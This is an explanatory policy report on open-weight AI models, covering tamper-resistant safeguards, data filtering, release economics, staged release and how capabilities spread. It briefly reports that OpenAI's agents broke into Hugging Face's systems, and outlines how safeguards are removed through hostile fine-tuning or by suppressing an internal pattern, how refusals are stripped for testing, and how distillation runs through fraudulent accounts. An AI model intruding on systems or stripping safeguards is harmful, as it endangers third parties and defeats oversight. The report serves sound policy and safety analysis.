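Some researchers think developers can make open weights safer in ways that last after publication. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist, makes this case in the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*. Researchers have mainly tried to make weights that resist tampering, or to keep hazardous material out of the training data so the model never learns it.

In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) developed a method of the first kind that simulates attacks during training. The developer trains a trial copy of the model on harmful material, as an attacker would, then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less, while checking that the model still does ordinary work well. The developer repeats this cycle with many simulated attacks. Tamirisa and colleagues reported that their safeguards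 survived hundreds of steps of hostile training, where a step is one round of adjustments to the weights.

Qi and colleagues (2024) then tested how durable such protections were. Small changes to the attack, in some cases just a different random starting point, could defeat them. The dangerous knowledge is still in the weights, and the safeguard only makes it harder to reach. The developer must choose a defence before publication, but attackers can keep trying new methods in private for years.

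Leaving the knowledge out avoids this problem. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). Some models were trained on the full text and others on filtered versions. The filter first flagged documents containing terms associated with dangerous biology. A classifier then screened many of the flagged documents, so that harmless ones would not be removed because of a single word. Filtering added less than 1 per cent to the computing needed for training.

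The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about knowledge useful for biological weapons, but did as well as the unfiltered models on unrelated subjects. O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models by training them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, for up to 10,000 steps. By the researchers' measure, the filtered models resisted this more than ten times better than models whose developers had added safeguards after the main training.

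The researchers also demonstrated a serious gap in filtering. A filtered model can still use the missing information if a user pastes it into a request or connects the model to a search engine that finds it. The models they tested were small. A frontier model has a hundred times as many weights and reasons much better, so it might use the remaining ordinary science to work out some of what the filter removed. Filtering also has to happen before training, so it does nothing about unfiltered models already in circulation.

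Filtering suits biology better than hacking. Much of the dangerous knowledge in biology is in a fairly small, recognisable set of texts, such as papers on how particular pathogens spread, and most users never need it. Hacking skill grows out of ordinary programming. To find a security flaw, a model has to work out what a program does and where it goes wrong, as it does when helping a programmer fix a bug. A filter strict enough to prevent hacking would probably ruin the model as a programming assistant. Anthropic had a similar problem in June, when the classifier it trained to block the Fable 5 jailbreak began flagging routine coding and debugging more often.

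A model can also practise hacking without any texts about it. It can attack a test program, find out immediately whether the attack worked and learn from the result, all inside a computer. In biology, each attempt would take a laboratory and weeks of work.

### What still limits a published model

Anyone who has the weights still needs suitable hardware to run them. To answer at a useful speed, a large model needs all its weights in fast memory. The memory required is the number of weights multiplied by the space each one takes. GLM-5.2 has 744 billion weights, according to Sivesind. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, they fill 1,488 gigabytes. The table compares this with Nvidia's H200, a data-centre chip with 141 gigabytes of memory, and a top gaming card, which has 32.

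| Bits per weight | Size of GLM-5.2 | H200 chips needed | Gaming cards needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 1,488 GB | 11 | 47 |
| 8 | 744 GB | 6 | 24 |
| 4 | 372 GB | 3 | 12 |

These are minimums, because the model also needs memory for the conversation it is working on. A standard server with eight H200s has 1,128 gigabytes, more than enough for the 8-bit version. Moonshot's Kimi K2, from 2025, has about a trillion weights, so it needs roughly a third more memory than GLM-5.2 at each level of compression. The same calculation applies to its successor, Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026. Every additional trillion weights takes another 500 gigabytes, even at 4 bits.

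An eight-chip server costs several hundred thousand dollars, more than most individuals can afford. Renting one costs a few tens of dollars an hour, which will not stop a company, a government or a well-organised criminal group. A user willing to wait longer for each answer can also run a compressed model from ordinary computer memory, which is cheaper. Hardware limits how many copies people can run and how fast, which hinders an attack that needs thousands of copies at once more than one that needs a single good answer.

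Because of the cost, many people who use large open-weight models never download them. They send requests to a company that runs the model on its own machines. That company has most of the powers that the developer of a hosted model has, including watching for misuse, turning customers away and dropping the model. Hugging Face can also remove a listing. If the main services all dropped a dangerous model, casual users would lose access, but people with their own copies and hardware could keep running it. Khawam argues that export controls can still work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints, the scarce inputs that users of a model cannot do without.

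Published models also lose their appeal as better ones appear. Few people have a practical reason to run the LLaMA of 2023. Even a new open-weight model may fall well short of the frontier. Moonshot concedes that Kimi K3 trails the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI overall, although it claims better results on some tasks. In July 2026, American and British government testers gave K3 a set of 41 hacking tasks, and it did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, on any of them. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on 20 tasks on average. The report takes the result as a sign that the alarm about open weights may exceed the threat.

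A model that falls behind its rivals can still do everything it could do before. If it can help somebody make a pathogen more dangerous, it will be just as much help in ten years, because the biology will not have changed. Hacking ability may lose value sooner, since software makers fix the flaws that people find. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, found that GLM-5.2 performed about as well on narrow hacking tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, a closed model released four months earlier. How long that level of skill stays dangerous depends on how quickly the owners of vulnerable systems install fixes. If nobody updates a hospital server, it will be as exposed to GLM-5.2 in 2030 as it was on the day Z.ai published the model's weights.

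## How to decide on a release that cannot be undone

A developer that hosts a model can publish its weights later, but cannot take them back once they are published. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, call open-weight releases "one-directional" for this reason. Irreversibility is a reason for care, but it does not settle whether to publish. People often make irreversible decisions, and economists have worked out when it is better to postpone them.

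### The value of waiting

In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and separately Claude Henry, studied choices such as whether to build on wilderness. A planner who builds now cannot restore the land if it later proves precious, but one who waits loses only a little time if it proves ordinary. The chance to learn more therefore makes waiting more valuable, even for a planner who is indifferent to risk, so it can be right to postpone a project whose expected benefits exceed its costs. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, calls this extra value quasi-option value and defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

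An example with invented numbers shows how this applies to a model. Suppose a published model brings a benefit of 10 in each of two periods, but there is a 10 per cent chance that it is dangerous, in which case publishing it does harm of 150. Nobody knows during the first period whether it is dangerous, but everybody knows by the start of the second.

| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If it is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
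|---|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 10 + 10 = 20 | 20 − 150 = −130 | 5 |
| Wait, then publish only if it is safe | 10 | 0 | 9 |

Waiting is better here, even though publishing at once does more good than harm on average. A developer who waits loses the first period's benefit but never publishes a dangerous model. With these benefits and this harm, waiting is better whenever the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds one in 14, or about 7 per cent. Publishing at once does more harm than good on average only when that chance exceeds about 13 per cent. Between those two figures, a developer who asks only whether publication does more good than harm will publish too soon.

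The result depends on the developer learning something in the meantime. If it would learn nothing by the second period, waiting would be worth nothing, because publishing then would bring a benefit of 10 against an expected harm of 15. A developer who holds back a model should therefore be able to explain what it expects to find out and how. It can run tests, or host the model and watch how people try to misuse it. But some facts emerge only after publication, such as what thousands of strangers can do with the weights.

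The 1974 result covers all-or-nothing choices with linear benefits, and economists disagree about how far it extends beyond them. Larry Epstein and others later argued that it often fails when a planner can choose how much to commit and the benefits are more complicated. Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002) reply in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* that it holds there too, except in unusual cases. Publishing a file is close to all-or-nothing, so this dispute matters little here.

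A more practical objection is that waiting can also have lasting effects. If firms spend years building their software around hosted models, the increasing returns that Arthur described may make it very expensive for them to switch to something else. The example leaves out this cost.

### When the harm would happen anyway

Now suppose that a rival has an equivalent model and will publish it at once, whatever the first developer does. If models of this kind are dangerous, the harm of 150 follows either way. Publishing at once is still worth 5. Waiting is now worth −5, because the developer gets a benefit of 10 in the second period but does not prevent the expected harm of 15. Even if the model proves dangerous, the developer may as well publish in the second period, since the harm has already occurred.

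This reversal illustrates the reasoning behind marginal risk, the harm a release adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. When the rival publishes regardless, the first developer's marginal risk is zero. But the example overstates the case for publishing, because it assumes that the rival's model causes all the harm and provides none of the benefit. If users could get the same benefit from the rival's model, a second release would add little harm or benefit.

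OpenAI estimated marginal risk before it published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers trained versions for biological and hacking misuse, then compared them with other models. They found that the larger model fell short of OpenAI's hosted model o3 but might slightly increase what open-weight models could do in biology.

The decision depends heavily on what the developer compares the model with. A hosted model may be able to plan an attack, but if its developer blocks most such requests, few attackers can use that ability. Comparing a new open-weight model with the hosted model's full ability would therefore make publication look safer than it is. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, the American developer Thinking Machines describes a stricter comparison, in which it compared its Inkling models with models that anyone could already download.

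Even a careful comparison can miss accumulating risk, because each release raises the baseline for the next. Suppose a rule allows any release that adds no more than half a percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. Ten releases can each pass and together add five points. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and ask developers to review the cumulative trend periodically. A firmer remedy would be to also compare every new model with a fixed baseline, such as what people could do before any capable model was available to download.

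Estimating marginal risk also requires an honest guess about whether rivals will publish. If two developers each publish because they expect the other to, they may together cause harm that neither thought it could prevent.

### The case for open weights

These questions became urgent in Washington in July 2026, after Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close to the best American models at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs.

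On 24 July a group of companies replied with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Fortune (2026) counted 25 signatories on the first day, and Willison (*Open letters about AI development*, 2026) counted 235 by 2 August. Google and OpenAI signed over the first weekend, although they offer mostly closed models (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign.

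The signatories want AI to reach factories, hospitals, farms and classrooms, and they think open weights make this affordable. An organisation can use a small, specialised model for routine work and pay frontier prices only for the hardest problems. It can keep its data on its own machines, adapt the model to its needs and avoid dependence on one supplier. Anthropic's customers had just experienced the risk of such dependence when they lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks in June. Willison thinks that episode made it reasonable to worry about limits on open weights too.

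The signatories concede that developers lose control of published weights, but they still think openness can make AI safer. They argue that closed models can be breached or can fail in ways outsiders cannot detect, and that if everyone relies on a few of them, one failure affects everyone. Attackers will use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models. With open weights, many teams can look for flaws and fix them.

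Research supports part of this. Thinking Machines credits open weights with much of what scientists know about the weakness of safeguards. Researchers examined the numbers inside models and discovered that training a model to refuse mainly affects the first few words of its answers, and that suppressing a single pattern in its internal activity could remove refusals. A researcher who can only send requests to a hosted model cannot do this work. Developers could give selected researchers access to the weights without publishing them, but then the developers would decide who can check their work.

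Hugging Face had a more immediate need for open weights that same month, when AI agents broke into its systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how staff used AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. They first tried frontier models from commercial providers, which meant submitting large amounts of real attack code. The providers' safeguards blocked these requests because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on Hugging Face's own machines, which kept the stolen passwords and keys in the log from being sent to an outside provider. They finished in hours what would usually take days.

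CBS News reports that the intruders turned out to be OpenAI's agents, so keeping weights closed had not prevented the attack. Yet Hugging Face, whose business is distributing open models, warned against reading the episode as an argument against safeguards on hosted models. Providers could solve part of the problem by giving known defenders a version with fewer restrictions, but Hugging Face would still have had to send its secrets to another company during the break-in.

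Evidence for the wider economic benefits is thinner. The signatories give no figures. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) found few studies of what open-weight models contribute to the economy, so they had to infer the likely gains from evidence on open science and open-source software. Many signatories also have money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run these models, cloud companies rent out those chips, and hundreds of smaller firms want to avoid paying frontier model prices.

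### The case for limits

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published his answer on 27 July. He wrote that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities a public good. He agreed with the signatories about access, customer control and, for some uses, competition. But on safety, he rejected their claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thought the opposite was at least as likely.

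His main example is biology. A capable enough model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, using widely available materials. Developing, making and distributing a vaccine or treatment would take years, even with a crash programme like the American one for Covid vaccines. Giving defenders the same model as attackers would not make up for this difference in speed. Defenders may be better placed in software, since one who finds a flaw first can sometimes fix it the same day.

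Amodei wants a law requiring safety tests before any sufficiently capable model, open or closed, is released. The tests would cover hacking, biology and alignment (whether the model pursues the aims its developers intended). He also wants stricter controls on chip sales to China and action against large-scale distillation. He leaves open the possibility that developers will find ways to make open weights safe. One method under study, which Anthropic has worked on, confines selected capabilities to a separate part of the model that the developer can leave out of the published file. According to Tse and colleagues, researchers have so far demonstrated the method only in small models.

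Anthropic sells hosted models, so it would gain if governments restricted free alternatives, and critics accused it of wanting that. Amodei's proposal treats open and closed models alike, but he does not say what should happen to a model that fails. A hosted model that failed might return with better filters, as Fable 5 did, but developers have no equally reliable fix for open weights. The same test could therefore block publication of the most capable open-weight models while allowing the release of hosted ones.

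### Banning Chinese models

Some American officials were reportedly considering whether to forbid American companies to use Chinese open-weight models. This proposal, which alarmed the signatories, was narrower than a general ban. Feng (2026) reports in *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* that these models were gaining users abroad and that their progress worried Washington. Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July, during this debate.

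Such a ban could keep any hidden flaws in Chinese models out of American products, deny Chinese developers some customers and influence, and leave more of the market to their American competitors. Companies that follow the law would probably comply.

The ban would do very little about misuse. Amodei argues that people planning an attack are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban would miss them. It also wouldn't stop an authoritarian government from using powerful AI for military superiority or repression, the danger that worries him most. That government could train its best model in secret and never publish it. The ban would, however, restrict defenders such as Hugging Face, an American company, from using Chinese models such as GLM-5.2.

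The US government could go further and forbid American developers to publish the weights of models above some level of capability. This would keep those models from spreading, but it would not apply to foreign developers such as Moonshot or Z.ai. According to Toh and Jain, a US government review in 2024 concluded that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor the models and act if they became more dangerous. The models have improved a great deal since then, so that conclusion needs rechecking.

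### Waiting for a first disaster

Scott Alexander, a blogger who takes the risks of AI seriously, stays neutral on open weights in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*. He values them because only an AI with open weights can really belong to its user, which he thinks may matter greatly if AI becomes central to life. He doubts that publishing ever more capable weights can continue indefinitely, but would rather wait for that to become clear than spend effort on a ban now.

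Alexander's reason is that people resist preparing for a threat and then rush to act after the first serious harm. Campaigning for early action is therefore hard, and should be reserved for dangers that give no usable warning. He thinks a hostile superintelligence is such a danger, because it would hide its intentions until it could win. He thinks criminal hacking would give warning, because it would do billions of dollars' worth of damage and governments would step in long before the internet collapsed.

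Alexander finds bioterrorism harder to dismiss. Most attempts fail, and the median non-state attack on Wikipedia's list killed no one. He expects AI to make attackers twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, and thinks even two deaths in an AI-assisted attack would provoke a ban. He admits that attacks are rare and AI progresses fast, so there might be no small attack before a catastrophic one.

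Irreversibility is another problem for his plan. A ban imposed after the first disaster would stop later releases, but the model used in the attack, and every model published before it, would still be in circulation. The plan therefore works only if danger grows gradually from one release to the next, so that society can live with the models already published when the disaster happens. It would fail if a single release were far more dangerous than the last, or if people later found a way to make old models much more capable. Özcan and colleagues draw the opposite lesson from the same uncertainty. They acknowledge that nobody has yet seen widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models, but warn that developers may discover that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after they have published it.

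### Releasing in stages

Several proposals aim to get most of the benefit of openness while learning as much as possible before the irreversible step. The oldest is staged release. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 in 2019 over fears of misuse. OpenAI published four versions of the model between February and November of that year, ranging from 124 million weights to 1.5 billion. Meanwhile, it looked for signs of misuse, had partners study how convincing readers found the text, and built a detector that recognised about 95 per cent of the largest model's output. It published the largest model after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

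Each of those stages was irreversible, because OpenAI gave away a larger file each time. Thinking Machines proposes stages that are mostly reversible, because it can withdraw access at any point before it publishes the weights. Selected defenders first send requests to a hosted model to find and fix weaknesses. They may then train it further on the company's machines to build better defences, while safety researchers study its internal workings. The public gets monitored access next, and the company might publish the weights only after that.

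The earlier example shows why this is attractive. Suppose hosting the model brings a benefit of 6 in the first period, instead of 10, and no harm. The developer then publishes the weights in the second period if the model has not proved dangerous, or if a rival has already published an equivalent.

| Choice | If the rival holds back | If the rival publishes at once |
|---|---|---|
| Publish at once | 5 | 5 |
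| Wait | 9 | −5 |
| Host first, then decide | 15 | 1 |

Hosting the model first is better than simply waiting in both cases. It is also better than publishing at once unless the chance that the rival will publish is above about 70 per cent, whereas simply waiting is better than publishing at once only if that chance is below about 30 per cent. These figures overstate the advantage of hosting, because people misuse hosted models too.

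A stage is useful only if the developer has enough time to learn from it and acts on what it learns. Tse and colleagues offer Z.ai's GLM-5.3 as a model of staged release because security partners tested it before wider access and publication. Yet when Anthropic's researchers later tried simple attacks on the published version, its safeguards mostly failed. Thinking Machines says it has not settled what evidence should justify moving from one stage to the next, or how to measure whether defenders are ready.

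### What to measure before publishing

Thinking Machines tested Inkling for harmful abilities and gave four outside organisations early access. It also trained versions that would comply with harmful requests, to see what an attacker could get by removing the model's refusals. These versions were no more useful for hacking or for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than existing open-weight models, so the company published Inkling's weights. This comparison measures only added risk, so Inkling could pass even if it and the existing models were all too dangerous.

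Özcan and colleagues propose a stricter, tiered approach, in which a developer should open a model only with credible evidence that its risks can be effectively mitigated, whatever other people have already published. They object that one company can release, with hardly any testing, the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release. They note, for example, that Meta published its most advanced models in 2025 without a public assessment against its own safety framework. Two of them suggest in Transformer that the weights of some future models might be available only to verified users.

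Toh and Jain propose tiers that cover users as well as developers. Models for learning would be open to everyone, models for research would carry conditions that tighten with capability, and nobody could freely download frontier models. Four things determine a model's tier: its capability, how independently it can act, how serious a failure would be in its field, and its purpose and safety record. A model is placed in the highest tier that any of these indicates, so a moderately capable model that can act for long periods without supervision could count as frontier. Toh and Jain would have an independent body assign the tiers. They would also test whether a model's safeguards survive training meant to remove them, and restrict access if they don't. Almost every capable open-weight model would do badly on that test today.

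The framework by Tse and colleagues, from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and Z.ai, is the most detailed about testing. They ask developers to judge a model by the worst that a well-resourced attacker could make it do through hostile training and direct changes to the weights. Developers should also check whether the safeguards survive compression, merging with other models and similar alterations, and compare the results with existing models and tools.

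Developers then weigh the model's abilities, its likely users and the conditions in which those users will run it against how well society could withstand the harm. The same model might be too dangerous this year but acceptable in three years, once hospitals have updated their software or companies that make DNA to order have begun checking what customers ask for. Developers use this judgement to place the model in one of three zones. They may publish a green model in full, should restrict or stage the release of a yellow one, and should suspend the release of a red one.

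The framework gives no formula for combining these factors, so a developer under commercial pressure can easily reach the answer it wants. It also recommends lighter testing for models well below the closed frontier. Here too the baseline moves, so a model with the same dangerous abilities would get less scrutiny each year as the frontier advances. The fixed red lines should catch the worst cases, but only if somebody tests whether models cross them.

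| Proposal | What the developer measures | Who judges | What a bad result leads to |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's staged release | How convincing the text is, whether software can detect it, misuse of smaller versions | The developer | The larger version stays private |
| Staged access (Thinking Machines) | Abilities without refusals compared with existing open models, misuse at each stage, defenders' readiness | The developer, with outside testers | Access stays at the current stage |
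| Tiers (Toh and Jain) | Capability, independence, field of use, purpose, durability of safeguards | An independent body | Narrower access or a higher tier |
| Risk zones (Tse and colleagues) | Worst-case abilities after tampering, durability of safeguards, added risk, society's defences | The developer, with outside audits for the most capable models | Restricted, staged or suspended release |
| Required testing (Anthropic) | Hacking, biological and alignment risks | Not specified | Not specified |

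Any of these procedures would give a careful developer better information before it publishes. Stopping a careless developer would require a law that applies wherever capable models are made. Amodei accepts that his tests would work only if China took part, and he thinks it might, because an AI-assisted pandemic would threaten China too.

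## How a capability spreads when nobody publishes it

Mustafa Suleyman, who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and later ran Microsoft's AI division, has made the best-known general argument that powerful technologies spread whatever their inventors want. His book *The Coming Wave* (2023) describes a cycle in which a useful technology attracts buyers, their money attracts competitors, competition lowers the price, and the lower price attracts more buyers. In *Containment for AI* (2024), he calls it a "seemingly immutable law" that every foundational technology becomes cheaper, easier to use and more widespread. In the 1440s Europe had one printing press, Gutenberg's in Mainz, and fifty years later about 1,000. Carl Benz had sold 69 cars eight years after he invented his first, but a century later the world had more than two billion combustion engines. Suleyman accepts that nuclear weapons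 have spread much less, but calls them "a very partial and uneasy exception".

The argument is partly circular, because people call a technology foundational only once it has spread. It also leaves out speed. The printing press took fifty years to cross Europe and the engine took over a century to spread worldwide, so a government can't use the law to predict whether a rival will match a new AI model in three months or ten years. Suleyman still sees a point in restraint. *Technology’s unintended consequences require a "containment" solution. But how?* (Suleyman, 2023) argues that inventors soon lose control of how others use their inventions, so societies need to be able to limit a technology, or even close it down, at any stage.

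When a developer keeps a model's weights private, the public can't download them. Rivals can still reach the same capability by learning or rediscovering the methods, waiting until training is cheaper, training on the model's answers, or stealing the weights. These routes differ greatly in how fast they are and how much a developer can do to block them.

### Copying the idea

AI companies used to publish many of their methods. OpenAI described the design, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019, but revealed almost nothing comparable about GPT-4 in 2023. Pilz, Heim and Brown observed in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that improvements had come to spread mainly through employees who changed companies. Developers of open-weight models still publish a good deal. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, has described ways to reduce the memory a model needs and to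 make training by trial and error cheaper. The leading companies read those papers too, so publication helps them as well as the companies that are behind.

Rivals can also work out a method for themselves once they know it exists, as the young physicists at Livermore did. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from a research organisation that measures trends in AI, gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team knew only the outline of its design, yet produced a rival called RoseTTAFold within seven months. RoseTTAFold scored about 80 per cent on a standard measure of accuracy, against AlphaFold 2's 90, and probably took about half the compute to train. Similarly, several other companies had "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering, within months of OpenAI releasing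 the first one, o1.

Even a follower that understood every new method on the day a model came out would still need perhaps three months to train its own. In practice it also has to find out which details matter. Z.ai and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, still use far more compute on experiments than on final training runs, which Epoch AI takes as a sign that they cannot simply copy what others have found. Scott Alexander recalls in Astral Codex Ten that he and other critics of OpenAI's original plan to be open assumed that AI would consist of algorithms, and that anyone who got hold of a leaked one could run their own frontier laboratory. The need for compute has made that much harder than they feared.

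### Waiting for training to get cheaper

The compute needed to reach a given level of ability also gets cheaper. Training a program to recognise the objects in a standard set of photographs with 93 per cent accuracy cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to two trends: the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the computing needed for image recognition about every nine months. Together these trends cut the cost of the same result by a factor of about three and a half each year.

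"Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities" distinguishes two effects of falling training costs. The access effect is that more people can afford to train a model of a given ability. The performance effect is that everyone, including the leaders, can train a better model for the same money. Suppose a capability costs $100 million to train today and the cost falls threefold every year. A company with $10 million can afford it in about two years, and a research group with $1 million in about four. By then, a leader that still spends $100 million gets training that would cost $10 billion today, so it is as far ahead of the research group as before.

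The leader's advantage disappears if further improvement stops being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99 per cent accurate since the early 2000s, so nobody gains much from a better one, and latecomers catch up. The same can be true of dangerous capabilities. If a model is already good enough to help someone make a pathogen, a better model elsewhere helps the victims only if it can protect them. Pilz and colleagues, like Amodei, doubt that defenders could rely on such protection in biology.

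A simple formula gives the time a follower needs to catch up with a fixed level of ability. Let F be the leader's cost divided by what the follower can spend, and g the factor by which the cost falls each year. After *t* years the cost has fallen by a factor of g multiplied by itself *t* times. The follower can afford the model once that equals F, which gives

t = ln F / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm.

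| Yearly fall in cost (g) | Time to close a tenfold gap | Time to close a hundredfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 6 times | 1.3 years | 2.6 years |
| 16 times | 0.8 years | 1.7 years |
| 60 times | 0.6 years | 1.1 years |

The rates in the table come from studies of algorithmic progress, and their estimates vary widely. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) found that the compute needed to predict text equally well fell about threefold a year between 2012 and 2023. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho and others, 2025) used models' scores on many tests and estimated a rate of about sixfold a year. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Aaron Scher, 2025) looked at models from 2023 to 2025 and put the rate between 16-fold and 60-fold a year, though Scher warned that his quick analysis might contain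 major mistakes.

The two rates differ partly because they count different things. The threefold rate covers the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Scher also counts the later stages, in which developers have recently made rapid gains by teaching models to reason, and anything else that lets a cheap model score well, such as training it on a better model's answers or specifically for the tests. His rate is therefore closer to how fast followers catch up in practice, while the threefold rate is closer to how fast they could catch up without anyone to copy.

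All four rates refer to compute. Chips also get cheaper, so a threefold fall in compute a year becomes roughly a fourfold fall in cost, and a follower closes a hundredfold gap in about three years. A follower can also catch up faster by spending more. If it doubles its spending every year while compute needs fall threefold, it catches up as quickly as it would with a fixed budget and a sixfold fall.

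Some followers may have moved faster than even the highest rate predicts. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5, released in August 2025, as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, released the following January. GPT-5 scores 150 on Epoch AI's index of general ability and Kimi K2.5 scores 148, a difference well within the margin of error. For an 11-fold gap, the formula gives a wait of 2.2 years at the threefold rate and seven months at the sixtyfold rate. Moonshot took less than six months. Epoch AI calls its estimate of GPT-5's compute speculative, so the real gap may have been smaller. If it wasn't, Moonshot had either unusually good methods or help from other companies' models.

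### Running models for less

Most people who use a capability never train a model, so the cost of running one matters more to them. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that in August 2025, models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were matching frontier performance within a year or less. The AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compares the prices of models that did equally well on its hacking tests. Tasks that both models could reliably solve cost $15.17 each with Claude Opus 4.6 and $6.12 with GLM-5.2. For Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, the prices were $12.50 and 28 cents. These are advertised prices, which include each company's profit or loss, so they do not show exactly how much computing the models need.

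In October 2026 Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for Mozilla's Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. The fixes were public but had not yet reached users. At that price, people with little money can afford sophisticated attacks. Low prices also attract ordinary customers. Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models were good enough for many routine tasks and could cost up to 50 times less.

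### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation lets a developer train its model to imitate a stronger one without access to the stronger model's weights. The developer sends the stronger model a large number of carefully chosen requests, discards the bad answers and trains its own model on the rest. It can also use the stronger model to grade its own model's answers. Companies routinely do this with their own models to make small, cheap versions for customers. The developer of a hosted model cannot fully prevent rivals from doing it too, because the model has to answer questions to be useful.

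The amount of text required is small by AI standards. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on about 800,000 examples from its reasoning model R1, roughly 4 billion tokens. A version with 32 billion weights scored 62 per cent on a set of very hard science questions, against 72 per cent for R1. A version with 1.5 billion weights scored only 34 per cent on those questions, but 84 per cent in mathematics, where R1 scored 97. So a small model can acquire a narrow skill from a larger model, but not all of its abilities.

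Epoch AI concludes from this and other patchy evidence that distillation can probably reduce the compute a follower needs several-fold, but not tenfold. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts, and some do better on popular tests than on other work. A model also seems to need a lot of practice by trial and error to reason well across many kinds of problem, and a follower has to fund that practice itself.

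Anthropic has made the most detailed accusations of unauthorised distillation. *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accuses DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, and attributes 13 million of them to MiniMax. Anthropic does not sell access in China, so the companies allegedly went through resellers that ran huge networks of accounts and replaced any that Anthropic banned. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff.

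The numbers then grew quickly. In June, Anthropic told two senators that the Chinese technology company Alibaba had conducted 28.8 million exchanges since April, according to Tom's Hardware. In September, it attributed more than 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, with a peak of nearly 3 million a day, ThePrint reports. The two periods overlap, so the figures can't be added together. Anthropic's September total for all the Chinese developers it suspected was nearly 200 million, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. OpenAI also said it had stopped an effort to extract its models' hidden reasoning, and it linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot, VOA reports.

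Moonshot denies that distillation explains Kimi K3's performance. It told a Chinese newspaper in July that the gains came from original changes to the model's architecture. Both sides could be partly right, since a company can improve its design and also train on a rival's answers. Anthropic counted the exchanges it considered suspicious, but the count doesn't measure how many were used in training or how much they improved anyone's model. Anthropic also competes with these companies, so independent evidence would be valuable. Some researchers have looked for it by comparing the words that different models overuse. The results suggest that DeepSeek stopped learning from OpenAI's models and started learning from Google's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight such evidence deserves, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models learned from DeepSeek's.

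Anthropic trains classifiers to detect distillation from patterns such as tens of thousands of near-identical requests from hundreds of linked accounts, since a single request to analyse some data looks harmless. It also checks the identity of customers in the categories that distillers have most often abused, and shares what it learns with other companies. It is also developing ways to make answers less useful for training without making them worse for customers. The law was little help, at least at first. Osmonbekov (2026) reported in June that American export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation.

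These defences seem to have had some effect by late 2026. People familiar with the companies told Reuters that better safeguards had helped to delay Z.ai's next flagship model, GLM-5.5, and had slowed Moonshot down. The report also said that Moonshot had begun distilling from Google's and Meta's models because getting training data from Anthropic's and OpenAI's had become harder. The sources were anonymous, and new American limits on overseas computing threatened further delays at the same time. Even so, the report suggests that a company can make distillation slower and more expensive, though the benefit depends on whether other companies with comparable models do the same.

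### Stealing the weights

A follower that stole a model would get all of it at once and skip the training run, but it would still need as much compute as a leader to train the next one.

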